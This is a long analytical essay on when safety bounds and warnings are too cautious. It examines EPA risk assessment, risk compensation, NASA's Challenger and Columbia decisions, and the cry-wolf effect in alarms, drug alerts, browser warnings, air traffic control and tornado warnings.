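Concern for their reputation can keep advisers from exaggerating. In *Keeping a Clean Reputation* (Deck and Tracy, 2020), participants could rate their advisers and choose between them using earlier ratings. Advisers showed little bias while their conflict of interest was hidden, but biased their advice once the experimenters disclosed it. A safety regulator usually has a reputation to protect too, and unlike these advisers it does not earn more by misleading people.

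Padding may also be a poor response when people discount warnings. Roulston and Smith modelled forecasters whose audience responds less often as false alarms increase. The forecasters issue a warning when the probability of bad weather exceeds a threshold w, and in the simplest version the share of people who respond equals w. If forecast probabilities are spread evenly from 0 to 1 and responding costs almost nothing, warnings prevent a share w(1 − w²) of all losses. This share peaks at 38%, when w is about 58%. With a threshold of 10%, warnings prevent only 10% of losses, because only 10% of people respond. Forecasters in this model should therefore warn less often than the cost of responding alone would suggest. The UK Met Office used a threshold of 60% for its early warnings of severe weather.

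Roulston and Smith assumed, rather than measured, the link between false alarms and compliance, which they call poorly understood. In their model, choosing the best threshold reduced expected costs by less than 5% when dangerous weather was rare and users were very intolerant of false alarms. Paté-Cornell (1986), in *Warning Systems in Risk Management*, had already included people's memory of earlier alerts in a model for designing warning systems. At least one agency has moved in a direction consistent with these models. According to Bushfire CRC's *Crying Wolf*, the US National Weather Service stated in 2010 that it was trying to reduce false alarms because it expected them to make the public complacent.

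The full loop, in which a regulator pads a safety bound because users discount it and users then discount it further, remains conjecture. Its best supported part is users' discounting. In one laboratory game, Bolton and Katok (2018), in *Cry Wolf or Equivocate?*, found that false alarms undermined flat recommendations more than they undermined stated probabilities. Advisers' padding has support from theory and from experiments in which advisers gained by exaggerating.

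### How uneven caution distorts priorities

A regulator with many hazards and a limited budget has to rank them, and it can get the order wrong if its bounds are looser for some hazards than for others. Nichols and Zeckhauser (1986) made this argument in *The Perils of Prudence* about the US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA), which assessed cancer risks by a "plausible upper bound" instead of a best estimate.

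The EPA's assessors chose the cautious option at almost every step. They often assumed that factories ran at full capacity, and they assumed that the most exposed person spent their whole life outdoors at the most polluted spot. They counted benign tumours in laboratory animals along with malignant ones, and used the results from the most sensitive strain. To extrapolate from high doses to low ones, they used a model whose estimates were often hundreds or thousands of times higher than those of other models. For one dry-cleaning fluid, analysts considered just two options for each of three factors and got risk estimates that differed by a factor of 35,000.

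Suppose substance A is twice as dangerous as substance B, but assessors overstate A's risk by a factor of 2 and B's by a factor of 10. B then looks two and a half times as dangerous as A. If the regulator bans B and manufacturers replace it with A, the ban doubles the risk. Applying the same rule to every substance would not solve the problem. If assessors always use the most sensitive species tested, for example, a substance tends to look more dangerous the more species researchers have tested it on.

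Nichols and Zeckhauser's main real-world example is the EPA's 1985 decision to reduce lead in petrol, which critics feared would increase emissions of benzene, a carcinogen. The benzene estimate was extrapolated from workers who had breathed several hundred parts per million to a public exposed to a few parts per billion. The lead estimate covered only effects seen at or near current exposures, and counted deaths from heart disease only among white men aged 40 to 59. Even so, the EPA thought cutting lead might prevent 5,000 deaths a year, whereas it attributed fewer than four cancer cases to benzene from service stations. The uneven caution did not change the decision, so the example shows how the distortion arises but not that it did harm.

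Nichols and Zeckhauser wanted regulators to use the expected risk, which is the average of the possible risks weighted by their likelihood. Suppose one chemical causes cancer in 1 user in 10,000 each year. Another has a 95% chance of being harmless and a 5% chance of causing cancer in 1 user in 1,000. The second has the higher upper bound, but its expected risk is 1 in 20,000, half that of the first. A regulator who compares upper bounds will choose the more dangerous chemical. People who especially fear cancer can give more weight to preventing it, but Nichols and Zeckhauser saw no reason to include that preference in the risk estimate.

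Caution about new products can also keep older, more dangerous ones in use, a problem Huber raised in *Exorcists vs. Gatekeepers in Risk Regulation* (1983). In *Beyond the Precautionary Principle* (2003), Sunstein objects more generally that the precautionary principle "offers no guidance at all" and urges regulators to take a wide view of the risks involved.

Some evidence suggests that the EPA's figures were too high. *Has Risk Assessment Become Too Conservative?*, a late-1980s review in Resources, reports that every re-evaluation proposed by then had lowered the estimated risk, generally by a factor of about 10. But assessors may have re-evaluated the most doubtful figures first, so the rest may have been less inflated. In Discover's *Who's Exaggerating?*, the director of health standards at the US workplace safety agency disputed the charge that risk experts are overcautious. Nichols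 and Zeckhauser themselves leave open whether conservative assessments raise or lower the total risk.

### Reasons to keep the slack

The case for conservatism starts from the difference in harm between the two possible mistakes. Refusing a safe crane may delay work by a few days, and a regulator can later lift the restriction, but accepting a dangerous crane may kill somebody. Nichols and Zeckhauser would reply that the acceptance threshold, not the risk estimate, should account for this difference, which is a good answer when analysts know the probabilities well.

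When they don't, the expected risk may be far above the most likely value. If there is a 99% chance that the best estimate is right and a 1% chance that the true risk is 1,000 times higher, the expected risk is about 11 times the best estimate. If uncertainty about the risk follows a lognormal distribution, the expected risk exceeds the 95th percentile once that percentile is more than about 220 times the median. The EPA's rival models disagreed by factors of this size. For some chemicals, then, an upper bound that looks extreme may be closer to the expected risk than the most likely value is.

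Calculating an expected value also requires a list of possibilities with a probability for each. Nichols and Zeckhauser accept that for many steps in a cancer assessment, these probabilities could come only from experts' personal judgement. The list also omits hazards nobody has thought of, so Hansson's case for spare margin still applies to them. According to the National Academies, a committee on risk assessment noted in 1983 that the most conservative assumption may be appropriate when science gives no basis for choosing between alternatives.

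A cautious default can also encourage research. If regulators assume the worst about an untested chemical, its manufacturer can gain by paying for tests. A manufacturer who suspects that tests would show worse than the most likely value does better not to test if regulators assume that value instead.

### Risk compensation

Another argument for slack is that people may take more risks when they feel safer. Peltzman (1975), in *Regulation of Automobile Safety*, argued that US safety rules had made accidents less harmful to drivers, who responded by taking more risks, and found the evidence "broadly consistent" with this. Robertson (1977), in *A critical analysis of Peltzman's "The effects of automobile safety regulation"*, describes the result as extra deaths outside the cars offsetting the lives saved inside them, and contrasts it with research showing that seat belts and federal design standards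 had substantially reduced deaths among car occupants. That research does not by itself refute Peltzman, since the offsetting deaths were among people outside the cars.

Later work supports a weaker version of the claim. Crandall and Graham (1984), in *Automobile safety regulation and offsetting behaviour*, found some offsetting behaviour in US data, but the direct benefits of the safety devices appeared much larger. Econlib's *What the Peltzman Effect Is and Isn't* cites a 2010 study of NASCAR stock-car racing, in which compulsory head-and-neck restraints almost eliminated serious injuries to drivers while accidents per race increased. A chapter on traffic safety on the website Science Serving Society uses the term "human behavior feedback" instead of "risk compensation", because users' responses vary too widely for a name that implies they always offset the benefit.

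The evidence on cars is less reassuring about safety bounds than it seems. A seat belt reduces the harm in each crash, which can outweigh an increase in crashes, but a tighter bound gives no physical protection. Suppose a hoist is rated for 10 tonnes and would actually fail at 20. If analysts show that 15 tonnes is safe and the owner starts lifting 15, the margin before failure falls from 10 tonnes to 5, and the hoist is no stronger than before. The owner can lift heavier loads, which may well be worth the smaller margin if the new analysis is sound. If the analysis is wrong, the heavier loads could cause an accident that the old margin might have prevented.

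### Separating looseness from cost and schedule pressure

In the bypass condition, believing that the bound is loose lowers r, while cost and schedule pressure raise G. If skipping the inspection saves more than $550, the foreman will skip it even while believing the official bound. If it saves less than $100, the foreman will inspect the crane even after discounting the bound tenfold. Between those two amounts, the decision depends on the foreman's belief about the bound, and the foreman will skip the inspection after discounting the bound tenfold but not while believing the official figure.

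Investigators can therefore look for cases in which one of the two changed and the other did not.

| What investigators compare | If looseness is the cause | If cost or schedule is the cause |
|---|---|---|
| Tight and loose bounds that are equally costly to obey | People bypass mainly the loose ones | People bypass both about equally |
| The same bound far from a deadline and close to one | Little difference | More bypasses close to the deadline |
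| The same bound after compliance becomes cheap | Bypasses continue | Bypasses largely stop |

*False Alarms, Tornado Warnings, and Tornado Casualties* uses a design like the first of these to test whether casualties vary across regions of the United States with the proportion of warnings that are false. Regions also differ in housing and weather, so such a study has to account for these differences.

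A loose bound can itself create pressure to bypass it, because it interrupts work more often. The alarm in the first example sounds about 51 times in 1,000 occasions, but would sound only 11 times if it gave false alarms on 1% of safe occasions instead of 5%. Operators may disconnect it because they are tired of stopping work, even if they think each alarm deserves attention. An employer could test this by paying operators in full for every stoppage and relaxing their production targets to match. If they still ignored the alarm, disbelief would be the likelier reason. An engineer's written estimate of the slack is also better evidence if it dates from before the project fell behind, since afterwards it is more comfortable to say that the bound was too cautious than to admit that the project was late.

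## Discounting a bad result because the method is known to be cautious

Discounting a bad result because the method usually overstates risk can be reasonable. For example, a shipper whose scales always read 5 kilograms too heavy should subtract 5 kilograms before rejecting a parcel as overweight. The subtraction is harder to defend when nobody knows how large the error is, or whether the scales still read too heavy for a parcel far bigger than any they have weighed before. Engineers and managers at NASA faced both problems before the agency lost the space shuttles Challenger and Columbia.

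### Columbia's tiles

The space shuttle Columbia took off on 16 January 2003. About 82 seconds later, a block of insulating foam broke off the external fuel tank and hit the left wing. The shuttle broke up on its return on 1 February, killing all seven crew. According to the Columbia Accident Investigation Board's *Report Volume I* (2003), analysts at Boeing, a NASA contractor, spent the first weekend of the flight estimating the damage. They had film of the strike but no clear picture of the wing. They estimated that the block was about 50 centimetres long and hit at about 230 metres per second, and both figures later proved very accurate.

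The analysts then used Crater, a formula that predicts how deep a piece of debris will dig into the tiles that protect a shuttle from the heat of re-entry:

p = 0.0195 × (L/d)^0.45 × d × ρ_P^0.27 × (V − V*)^(2/3) / (S_T^(1/4) × ρ_T^(1/6))

Here p is the depth of the hole, and L, d and ρ_P are the length, diameter and density of the foam. V is the foam's speed perpendicular to the surface, and V* is the speed needed to break the tile's hard coating. S_T and ρ_T are the strength and density of the tile, and 0.0195 is a constant engineers fitted to test results. The formula was developed from one written in 1966 for tiny meteoroids hitting Apollo spacecraft. NASA mostly used it on launch days to judge whether ice falling from the tank was dangerous.

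Crater predicted a hole deeper than the tile was thick, which would have exposed the aluminium frame to the heat of re-entry. The engineers expected less damage for two reasons. In tests with small projectiles, Crater had predicted deeper holes than the projectiles made. The formula also ignored the bottom layer of each tile, which is denser and much stronger than the rest. The engineers concluded that the foam had not reached the frame.

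The table compares the tests behind Crater with the Columbia calculation, in the US units that the engineers used.

| Quantity | Tested or validated range | Columbia calculation |
|---|---|---|
| Volume of debris | Up to 3 cubic inches | 1,200 cubic inches |
| Largest block | 3 × 1 × 1 inches | 20 × 10 × 6 inches |
| Diameter (d) | 0.4 to 2 inches | 6 inches |
| Length divided by diameter (L/d) | 1 to 20 | 3.3 |
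| Density of foam | 1 to 3 pounds per cubic foot | 2.4 pounds per cubic foot |
| Speed | Up to 810 feet per second | About 700 feet per second |
| Type of tile | LI-900 | LI-900 and LI-2200 |

The block had 400 times the volume of the largest test piece, and the engineers thought at the time that the figure might be 640. But volume does not appear in the formula. An analyst who checked each of the formula's inputs would have found that the speed, the density and the ratio of length to diameter were within their limits, and that only the diameter was outside, by a factor of three.

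Engineers called Crater "conservative" because it had overstated the damage in one set of tests. For the same speed and materials, its predicted depth is proportional to L^0.45 × d^0.55, where L is the length of the debris and d is its diameter. The prediction is therefore about 11 times deeper for a cylinder 20 inches long and 6 inches wide than for a test cylinder 3 inches long and 3/8 of an inch wide. If the real depth grows faster than that, a formula that overstates small holes will eventually understate large ones. Nobody had tested larger pieces, because NASA did not believe that such debris could hit a shuttle.

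There was also a physical reason to doubt that the overestimate would carry over to a much larger piece of foam. On a slide shown to mission staff, the engineers noted that soft foam needs a lot of energy to get through a tile's coating but can do significant damage once it is through. A small piece might use up most of its energy on the coating, but a block 400 times larger would have plenty left.

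The argument about the dense bottom layer gave the correct direction of the error, but the engineers had not measured its size. The small-projectile tests were little help. In one, a one-inch cube of foam dug only 0.6 centimetres into the tile, not deep enough to show how the dense layer would behave.

Past flights offered better evidence. In 1992 a piece of foam about 66 by 25 centimetres broke off the same part of the tank, and the shuttle landed with a gouge only 1.3 centimetres deep. A tile specialist cited strikes of this kind in an email on 22 January and expected similar damage this time. But he added that at 200 to 400 of the 23,000 tile positions under the shuttle, a large enough piece could cause the loss of the vehicle and crew. The conclusion therefore depended on where the foam had hit, which nobody knew.

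### Whether the discount decided the outcome

The engineers who discounted Crater's result still wanted the military to photograph the wing, but managers cancelled the request. On 24 January the engineers told the head of the mission evaluation room that they had found no threat to the flight, but stressed how uncertain the analysis was. He passed the conclusion on to senior managers and mentioned the uncertainty only briefly. The most important slide was headed "Review of Test Data Indicates Conservatism for Tile Penetration", and the size of the block appeared only at the bottom. Edward Tufte, an expert on presenting information quoted by the Columbia Accident Investigation Board, suggested "Review of Test Data Indicates Irrelevance of Two Models" as a better heading.

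Inexperience contributed too. The analyst who ran Crater had used it only twice before and had reservations about applying it to this block. Boeing had just moved the work from California to Houston, and nobody consulted the more experienced engineers in California.

Crater's looseness explains why the engineers discounted its result better than it explains the managers' decisions. The engineers' belief that Crater overstated damage came from tests made years before the flight, so schedule pressure cannot have caused it. The managers, however, had agreed on 17 January, before any analysis had started, that the strike was harmless. They relied on earlier flights that had survived foam strikes, and they were under pressure to deliver a section of the International Space Station by February 2004. Finding that foam strikes were dangerous would have forced them to delay the next launch. The board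 concluded only that this pressure "may have begun to influence" their decisions. They might well have refused the photographs even if Crater had never overstated damage.

### The leading edge, where the fatal hole was

The foam made the fatal hole in the front edge of the wing, which is covered with panels instead of tiles. The panels are made of reinforced carbon-carbon, a hard and brittle heat-resistant material. Crater was not intended for them, as the board member Sally Ride told reporters in a briefing published by SpaceRef. The engineers assessed the panels with a similar formula, which was meant to help designers choose how thick to make them. Others had calibrated it in 1984 by firing small cylinders of ice at the material.

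This formula indicated that debris would penetrate a panel if it struck at more than 15 degrees. One of the possible paths that analysts had calculated for the foam struck the leading edge at 21 degrees. The engineers judged that the foam would not get through at that angle because it is less dense than ice. Some of them were uncomfortable with this argument, but they did no further calculation. Spaceflight Now's *Columbia Accident Investigation Board Findings* reports the board's finding that the conclusion rested mainly on judgement and experience instead of analysis.

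Simple arithmetic would have raised doubts. The foam block weighed over 20 times as much as the ice cylinders, because ordinary ice is about 24 times as dense as the foam but the block had more than 500 times the volume. Foam's low density makes it less dangerous than an equal volume of ice, but these volumes were far from equal. During the flight, the chair of the mission management team asked whether the foam's density ruled out dangerous damage. The head of shuttle integration replied that it did not, and listed the carbon panels among the most critical areas.

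After the accident, investigators fired full-size blocks of foam at both materials. In *Impact Testing of the Orbiter Thermal Protection System*, Kerr reports that five shots at tiles, at angles of 5 to 13 degrees, did very little damage, none of it critical. A shot at a carbon panel from the same part of the wing as Columbia's breach made a hole 41 by 42.5 centimetres.

The Columbia Accident Investigation Board's *Impact Modeling* (2003), an analysis by the Southwest Research Institute, explains the result for the tiles. A tile starts to crush when the foam's speed straight into the surface exceeds 68 metres per second. A block travelling at 236 metres per second reaches that speed only if it strikes at more than 16.8 degrees. At 8 degrees, the speed into the surface is 33 metres per second. A block spinning 30 times a second could crush the tile even at that angle, because the spin would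 add up to 45 metres per second at the block's edge. At the later estimate of 18 turns a second, the total would be about 60 metres per second, just below the limit.

The engineers' conclusion about the tiles was therefore probably right for shallow strikes, though their evidence did not justify it. It was less reliable for steeper strikes, and they had estimated only that the angle was less than 20 degrees. If the tiles were 20% weaker than expected, the critical angle would fall to about 10 degrees.

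Crater predicted severe damage to Columbia's tiles, and the tests suggest that it was too pessimistic. NASA's teaching study *Columbia's Last Mission* describes the result as suggesting "a gaping hole" in the wing, which makes it sound like a correct prediction of the accident. The fatal mistake was to discount the threat to the carbon panels, and engineers based that judgement on the density of foam, not on a record of false alarms from the formula. Columbia is therefore strong evidence against extrapolating far beyond the tests, but weaker evidence that engineers should always believe a cautious model. Discounting the tile result may still have done harm, because it supported the general message that the shuttle was safe.

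### Challenger and the safety factor of three

Challenger broke apart 73 seconds after launch on 28 January 1986, killing its crew of seven, because hot gas had escaped through a joint in one of its booster rockets. Rubber O-rings were supposed to seal the joint. On an earlier flight, gas had eroded a ring to a depth of a third of its radius. In an experiment, a ring had failed only when it was cut a full radius deep. Officials compared the two depths and spoke of "a safety factor of three".

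The physicist Richard Feynman, a member of the presidential commission on the accident, rejected this use of "safety factor" in *Personal Observations on Reliability of Shuttle*. He compared the O-ring to a bridge designed to carry three times its expected load. If the expected load cracks a beam a third of the way through, the bridge has no safety factor, even though it is still standing. The designers had not expected the O-rings to erode, so any erosion meant that something was happening that they did not understand.

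The factor of three was not reassuring, because nobody could rule out much worse erosion on another flight. Erosion varied from flight to flight and from joint to joint, and nobody knew why. NASA predicted it with a formula that engineers had obtained by fitting a curve to test data, some of which showed twice as much erosion as the curve. If the formula predicted erosion to a third of the radius, the real figure could therefore be two-thirds, which would reduce the factor from 3 to 1.5 even without the other uncertainties. One of these was the strength of the gas stream, which depended on unpredictable holes in the putty that protected the joint. Gas had also blown past rings that it had not eroded through, and the factor of three did not cover that failure.

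The record of earlier flights was also too short to show that the risk was low. By the formula for clean records, 24 flights without a loss give a 95% upper limit of about 12% on the risk per flight. Feynman found that working engineers put the risk of losing a shuttle at roughly 1 in 100 and managers at 1 in 100,000.

These officials treated a warning sign as a measurement of spare strength. Unlike the Columbia engineers, they had no cautious prediction to discount, but both groups made the mistake of relying on a comparison with past results instead of understanding how bad the next case could be.

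### How deviations came to be accepted

The sociologist Diane Vaughan named this process the normalisation of deviance and described it in *The Challenger Launch Decision* (1996). The Columbia Accident Investigation Board, which drew on her work, describes the history of both the O-rings and the foam in the same way. The design rules allowed neither erosion nor foam strikes. When the first case occurred, engineers analysed it, concluded that the shuttle could tolerate the damage, and let the next flight go ahead, which set a precedent. They then took later cases as signs that the shuttle was behaving as predicted, and each time a larger case ended safely, they extended the range of damage they considered normal.

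The trend was hard to see because the shuttle had many faults on every mission and one more did not stand out. Engineers also examined the incidents one at a time, often with several incident-free flights in between. By the time of the Columbia accident, NASA treated foam damage mainly as a maintenance cost.

The board used this history to criticise Feynman's comparison of flying with eroded seals to Russian roulette, in which surviving the first shot is little comfort for the next. The board replied that someone who plays Russian roulette knows they may be about to die, whereas NASA's staff did not see the risk that way. This is a fair point about what people believed, but Feynman's argument was about evidence, and a safe flight was weak evidence about the next one whether or not anyone felt in danger.

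Parts of the Challenger record fit the theory less well. The board notes that booster engineers documented their growing concern about the joint, and that it found no similar documents about the foam. The erosion had therefore become normal to many managers but not to all of the engineers. The presidential commission also found that NASA had required its contractor to prove that the launch was unsafe, when it should have required proof of safety. That looks more like managers using their authority than like a belief everyone shared. The board also calls schedule and budget "equally influential" in NASA's response to both problems.

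Vaughan's theory is also easier to apply after an accident than before one. Any organisation that runs complicated machines has to accept some deviations, and NASA did ground the shuttles for faults it considered serious, such as damaged wiring. The theory explains how people can stop noticing a danger, but an engineer can't use it to work out which of today's tolerated faults is the dangerous one.

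### When discounting is sound

Feynman describes how the US Federal Aviation Administration was considering a discount with proper conditions. It treated a cracked turbine blade as a failed one, although an engine can run for some time before a crack breaks the blade. The agency was thinking of letting manufacturers count some of this extra time if they analysed it carefully with known models, stayed within a known range of experience and used thoroughly tested materials.

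Feynman judged that the shuttle's main engine met none of these conditions. NASA had set the limit for one set of blades at 1,375 seconds of full-power running, the point at which inspectors had first found a crack. Defenders of the limit called it cautious because it was less than half the 3,800 seconds that one turbine had run without cracks. But two other turbines that had run for at least 3,800 seconds had 17 cracked blades between them, and cracks appeared in later experiments after only 1,150 seconds.

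Together with the two accidents, this suggests three conditions for a sound discount. Engineers must know that the method overstates the risk, not just that it is inaccurate. The new case must fall within the conditions under which they have checked the method against real results. They must also calculate the correction and compare the corrected figure with the limit.

Suppose a formula predicted holes between 1.5 and 4 times too deep in nine tests, and now predicts a 60-millimetre hole in a 50-millimetre tile. The tests support dividing the prediction only by 1.5, the smallest overestimate, and not by 4, which would give 15 millimetres. Dividing by 1.5 gives 40 millimetres, which leaves 10 millimetres of the tile intact. If the tile were 30 millimetres thick, the corrected prediction would still be a hole right through it. Even dividing by 1.5 may correct too much. If the new case is of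 the same kind as the nine tests, there is a 1 in 10 chance that its overestimate is smaller than any of theirs. If it is a different kind of case, as Columbia's was, nobody can calculate that chance.

The discount in the Southwest Research Institute's study of the carbon panels meets these conditions. The analysts first calculated the force of the foam as if the panel could not move, which they knew was a simplification. They then let the simulated panel move and bend. In one test case, the panel moved away from the foam at an average of 8.9 metres per second, which softened the blow. It also bent into a steeper angle, which made the blow harder by the equivalent of about 1.5 metres per second. The analysts needed this calculation to tell whether the overall correction would raise or lower the force. The correction lowered the maximum force by about 5% for one panel and 10% for the other.

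The corrected figure was still an upper bound, because it left out the drop in pressure as the foam springs back or breaks up. The analysts checked whether this made the figure far too high. They found that the force usually peaked within about 2 milliseconds, before most of the drop in pressure could take effect, so they kept the figure and treated it as close to the real one.

| What people discounted or relied on | Was the direction of error known? | Was the case in the tested range? | Did they calculate the correction? | What happened |
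|---|---|---|---|---|
| Crater's result for Columbia's tiles | Only for small debris | No | No | Later tests found little damage at shallow angles |
| The ice formula for the leading edge | Only for debris of equal size | No | No | Fatal hole |
| The O-ring "safety factor of three" | No | No | Only with a poorly fitting formula | Fatal leak |
| The fixed-panel assumption in the investigation | Yes, after calculation | Yes, it copied the conditions of the tests | Yes, 5% and 10% | The analysts obtained a better estimate |

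The institute's analysts had months to work and real panels to shoot at, while the engineers had neither during the flight. Formal re-analysis of this kind is closer to tightening a bound than to discounting it. When there is no time for it, engineers can still gather evidence about the case itself, as the Columbia team tried to do by asking for photographs.

### What accident reports cannot show

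Accident reports cannot show how often discounting goes wrong, because they cover only the cases that ended in disaster. Two disasters would produce two reports whether engineers had discounted 10 alarming results or 10,000. Discounting would be reckless in the first case but might be sensible in the second, depending on the burden of acting on the other 9,998 results. Problems on flights that end safely can also go unnoticed. The Columbia Accident Investigation Board found that foam had come off the same part of the tank on at least seven flights, and that NASA had not noticed two of these cases until the board ordered a review of old images. Columbia flew both of those missions and landed safely. After one of them, inspectors counted 290 marks on its tiles, about twice the average, without discovering the missing foam.

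Organisations could fill this gap by recording every discounted result and what happened afterwards. NASA had some of the data it needed, since shuttles returned with an average of 143 marks on their tiles. During Columbia's last flight, Boeing was comparing the predicted and measured damage from a 1997 mission. But such a comparison requires knowing the size and speed of the debris as well as the depth of the hole, and nobody knew what had made most of the marks.

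## Ignoring warnings that are usually false

The shuttle engineers had days to judge one alarming result, but a nurse, an air traffic controller or a programmer may have seconds to judge a warning and may get another within minutes. The earlier calculation with Bayes' rule showed that when a danger is rare, most warnings from even a sensitive alarm can be false. People who work with such an alarm soon learn this. Researchers have studied whether they then ignore the true warnings along with the false ones, which is known as the cry-wolf effect.

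### Alarm reliability in the laboratory

In *Human Probability Matching Behaviour In Response To Alarms Of Varying Reliability*, Bliss, Gilson and Deaton (1995) gave 138 students a demanding task and interrupted it with cockpit alarms, of which 25%, 50% or 75% were true. About 90% of the students matched their response rate to the alarms' reliability, so they responded to roughly a quarter of the alarms when a quarter were true. The rest responded to all the alarms or to none.

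Matching is a poor strategy when all the alarms look alike. Suppose 25 of 100 alarms are true, responding to an alarm costs $1, and ignoring a true one costs $10. Responding to every alarm costs $100, and ignoring them all costs $250. Responding to 25 alarms at random costs $25 and misses about 19 of the true ones, for a total of about $212. Matching makes more sense if people can tell which alarms are more likely to be true, as workers outside the laboratory often can.

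False alarms can also do harm when people don't ignore them. In *On The Independence of Compliance and Reliance*, Dixon, Wickens and McCarley (2006) had 32 students use a joystick to keep a drifting target centred while watching a gauge that was deliberately hard to read. The students had to press a key when the gauge left its safe range, which it did in 40 of 80 trials. Three of the four groups had an automatic aid that gave a spoken warning when it detected this, and the students knew which kind of mistake their aid made.

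| Automatic aid | Correct alarms | False alarms | Missed failures | Average time to report a failure | Detection score (d′) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | – | – | 0.82 s | 3.03 |
| Perfect | 40 | 0 | 0 | 0.42 s | 3.20 |
| Prone to false alarms | 40 | 32 | 0 | 1.91 s | 2.04 |
| Prone to misses | 8 | 0 | 32 | 0.88 s | 2.61 |

The detection score measures how well people tell failures from normal readings, and a score of zero means guessing. Students whose aid gave false alarms did worse than students with no aid, even though the aid never missed a failure. They agreed with 93% of its correct alarms. Their long delays suggest that they checked the gauge each time before agreeing, but they still accepted 35% of the false alarms. These figures imply that they missed about 7% of the real failures and reported a failure in about 30% of the trials that had none.

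Psychologists use "compliance" for acting on an alarm and "reliance" for assuming that all is well when no alarm sounds. False alarms seem to damage reliance as well as compliance. Students with the false-alarm aid steered worse than those with the perfect aid even while no alarm was sounding, which suggests that they were checking the gauge unnecessarily. Dixon and colleagues offer several possible reasons, one of which is that a false alarm is obvious at once, while a missed failure may go unnoticed. The experiment had only eight students in each group, and more than half of the false-alarm aid's warnings were true, a far higher share than for many real alarms.

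### What an override rate measures

Outside the laboratory, the figure most often quoted is the override rate, the share of warnings that people dismiss. On its own, it can't show whether they are doing harm by dismissing them. Suppose two doctors each receive 1,000 warnings about prescriptions, of which 100 matter, and each overrides 900, a rate of 90%. One reads the warnings and overrides only the 900 that don't matter, while the other overrides nine in ten without reading them and so dismisses about 90 of the 100 that matter.

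Whether doctors are right to override a drug warning depends heavily on the type of warning. The review *Overriding of Drug Safety Alerts in Computerized Physician Order Entry* (van der Sijs, Aarts and colleagues, 2006) found that doctors overrode between 49% and 96% of drug safety warnings. *Overrides of Medication-Related Clinical Decision Support Alerts in Outpatients* (Nanji, Slight and colleagues, 2014) found that doctors overrode about 53% of some 157,000 warnings, and that about 53% of a sample of those overrides were appropriate. Among the sampled overrides, 92% were appropriate for allergy warnings, but only 12% for advice on adjusting doses to a patient's kidney function. A hospital that tried to lower its total override rate might therefore focus mostly on allergy warnings that doctors were right to dismiss.

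Bedside monitors are harder to study, because a nurse may have a good reason for not coming at once. Bonafide, Lin and colleagues (2015) filmed nurses at work for *Association Between Exposure to Nonactionable Physiologic Monitor Alarms and Response Time in a Children's Hospital*. About 87% of alarms about patients' condition in intensive care, and 99% on an ordinary ward, needed no action. Nurses took longer to respond when their patients had set off more of these non-actionable alarms in the previous two hours. This fits the cry-wolf effect, but nurses may also be busier when there are many alarms, and busy nurses respond more slowly whatever they believe about the monitor.

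### Browser warnings and the design of the message

How easily people can dismiss a warning also matters. In *Alice in Warningland*, Akhawe and Felt (2013) recorded how Firefox and Chrome users responded to more than 25 million security warnings. Users clicked through about a tenth of Firefox's warnings about malicious or fraudulent sites and about a quarter of Chrome's. Both browsers also displayed a warning when they could not verify a website's identity or set up a secure connection, often because of a harmless configuration mistake by the site's owner. Users clicked through a third of these warnings in Firefox and 70% in Chrome.

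The warnings concerned the same kind of problem, so a difference in false alarms is unlikely to explain the whole gap. The two groups of users may have differed, and Firefox could store a user's decision to trust a site, which spared them repeated warnings. Google then redesigned Chrome's message. *Improving SSL Warnings* (Felt, Ainslie and colleagues, 2015) reports that the new version made the safe choice prominent and the option to proceed less so, and that nearly 30% more of all users turned back. Users did not understand the threat much better than before.

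The redesign made the warning harder to bypass without making it more accurate. It probably protected some people from real attacks, but many of the additional users who turned back were avoiding a harmless page. The number of users who obeyed the warning therefore cannot show whether the tradeoff was worthwhile.

### Air traffic controllers and conflict alerts

Air traffic controllers receive an automatic conflict alert when a computer predicts that two aircraft will come too close. *Nuisance alerts in operational ATC environments* (Friedman-Berg, Allendoerfer and Pai, 2008) estimated that 62% of these alerts were unnecessary for aircraft en route and 44% for those near airports. For warnings that an aircraft is too low, the estimates were 91% en route and 61% near airports. Officials had disabled this kind of warning at Guam before a fatal crash in 1997. In a West African system, experts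 classed 313 of 315 conflict alerts as false (*The impacts of systematic false alarms on air traffic controllers' situation awareness*, 2024).

In *Human Factors Analysis of Safety Alerts in Air Traffic Control*, Friedman-Berg and colleagues found in records from US control centres and towers that controllers did not respond to most alerts, and that many alerts were very brief. They estimated how many alerts were unnecessary partly from how often and when controllers responded, so they might have counted a true alert that a controller wrongly ignored as unnecessary. Their figures therefore cannot show that the controllers were right to ignore the alerts.

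Wickens, Rice and colleagues (2009) avoided this problem in *False alerts in air traffic control conflict alerting system* by using recorded aircraft paths to decide which alerts were true. Of the 495 conflict alerts they examined, 45% were false, with rates at different centres ranging from 28% to 58%. Controllers at centres with more false alerts left more alerts unanswered, but the researchers found no evidence that the unanswered alerts were true or that these controllers responded more slowly. Often the controllers had changed an aircraft's course before the alert sounded.

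A simple count of responses cannot distinguish a controller who ignored an alert from one who had already separated the two aircraft and had nothing left to do. Controllers also watch the same aircraft on radar, so they can judge an alert against what they already know, whereas the students in the experiments had a gauge they could barely read. Consistent with this, Wickens and colleagues found that controllers complied less with alerts about conflicts that were hard to picture.

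The result is reassuring, but it rests on a comparison of only five facilities, according to *Conflict Alerts and False Alerts in En-Route Air Traffic Control* (Wickens, Rice and colleagues, 2009), an account of the work with 497 alerts. With so few facilities, a modest cry-wolf effect could be hard to distinguish from other differences between them. The study also covers professionals whose whole job is to watch for the danger, so its findings may not apply to people with other things to do.

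### Tornado warnings

About three-quarters of tornado warnings in the United States are false alarms, meaning that nobody confirms a tornado in the area and period covered by the warning. Simmons and Sutter's *False Alarms, Tornado Warnings, and Tornado Casualties*, the regional comparison mentioned earlier, covered 1986 to 2004 and allowed for other differences between tornadoes. An increase of one standard deviation (a typical amount of variation) in the share of warnings that were false was associated with 12% to 29% more deaths and 14% to 32% more injuries.

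These are the most serious consequences that any of the field studies links to false alarms. However, Simmons and Sutter measured casualties, not what people did in response to warnings, and their analysis may have missed regional differences such as how quickly help arrives.

For *Tornadoes, Social Science, and the False Alarm Effect*, Trainor, Nagele and colleagues (2015) surveyed 804 households by telephone after 17 storms or warnings, usually within a few weeks. People in counties with a higher false-alarm ratio were less likely to have protected themselves. According to the statistical model, a 10-percentage-point increase in the ratio lowered the odds of taking any protective action by about 18%, and the odds of taking shelter instead of doing nothing by about 39%.

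Yet the same people had little idea how often the warnings were false. When asked to rate how often false alarms happened on a scale from 1 to 10, 65% answered 1 or 2, although more than half of the warnings were false in most of the areas. Their ratings also did not predict what they did. It is hard to see how a false-alarm ratio could discourage people who haven't noticed it, unless they react to individual false alarms without keeping count.

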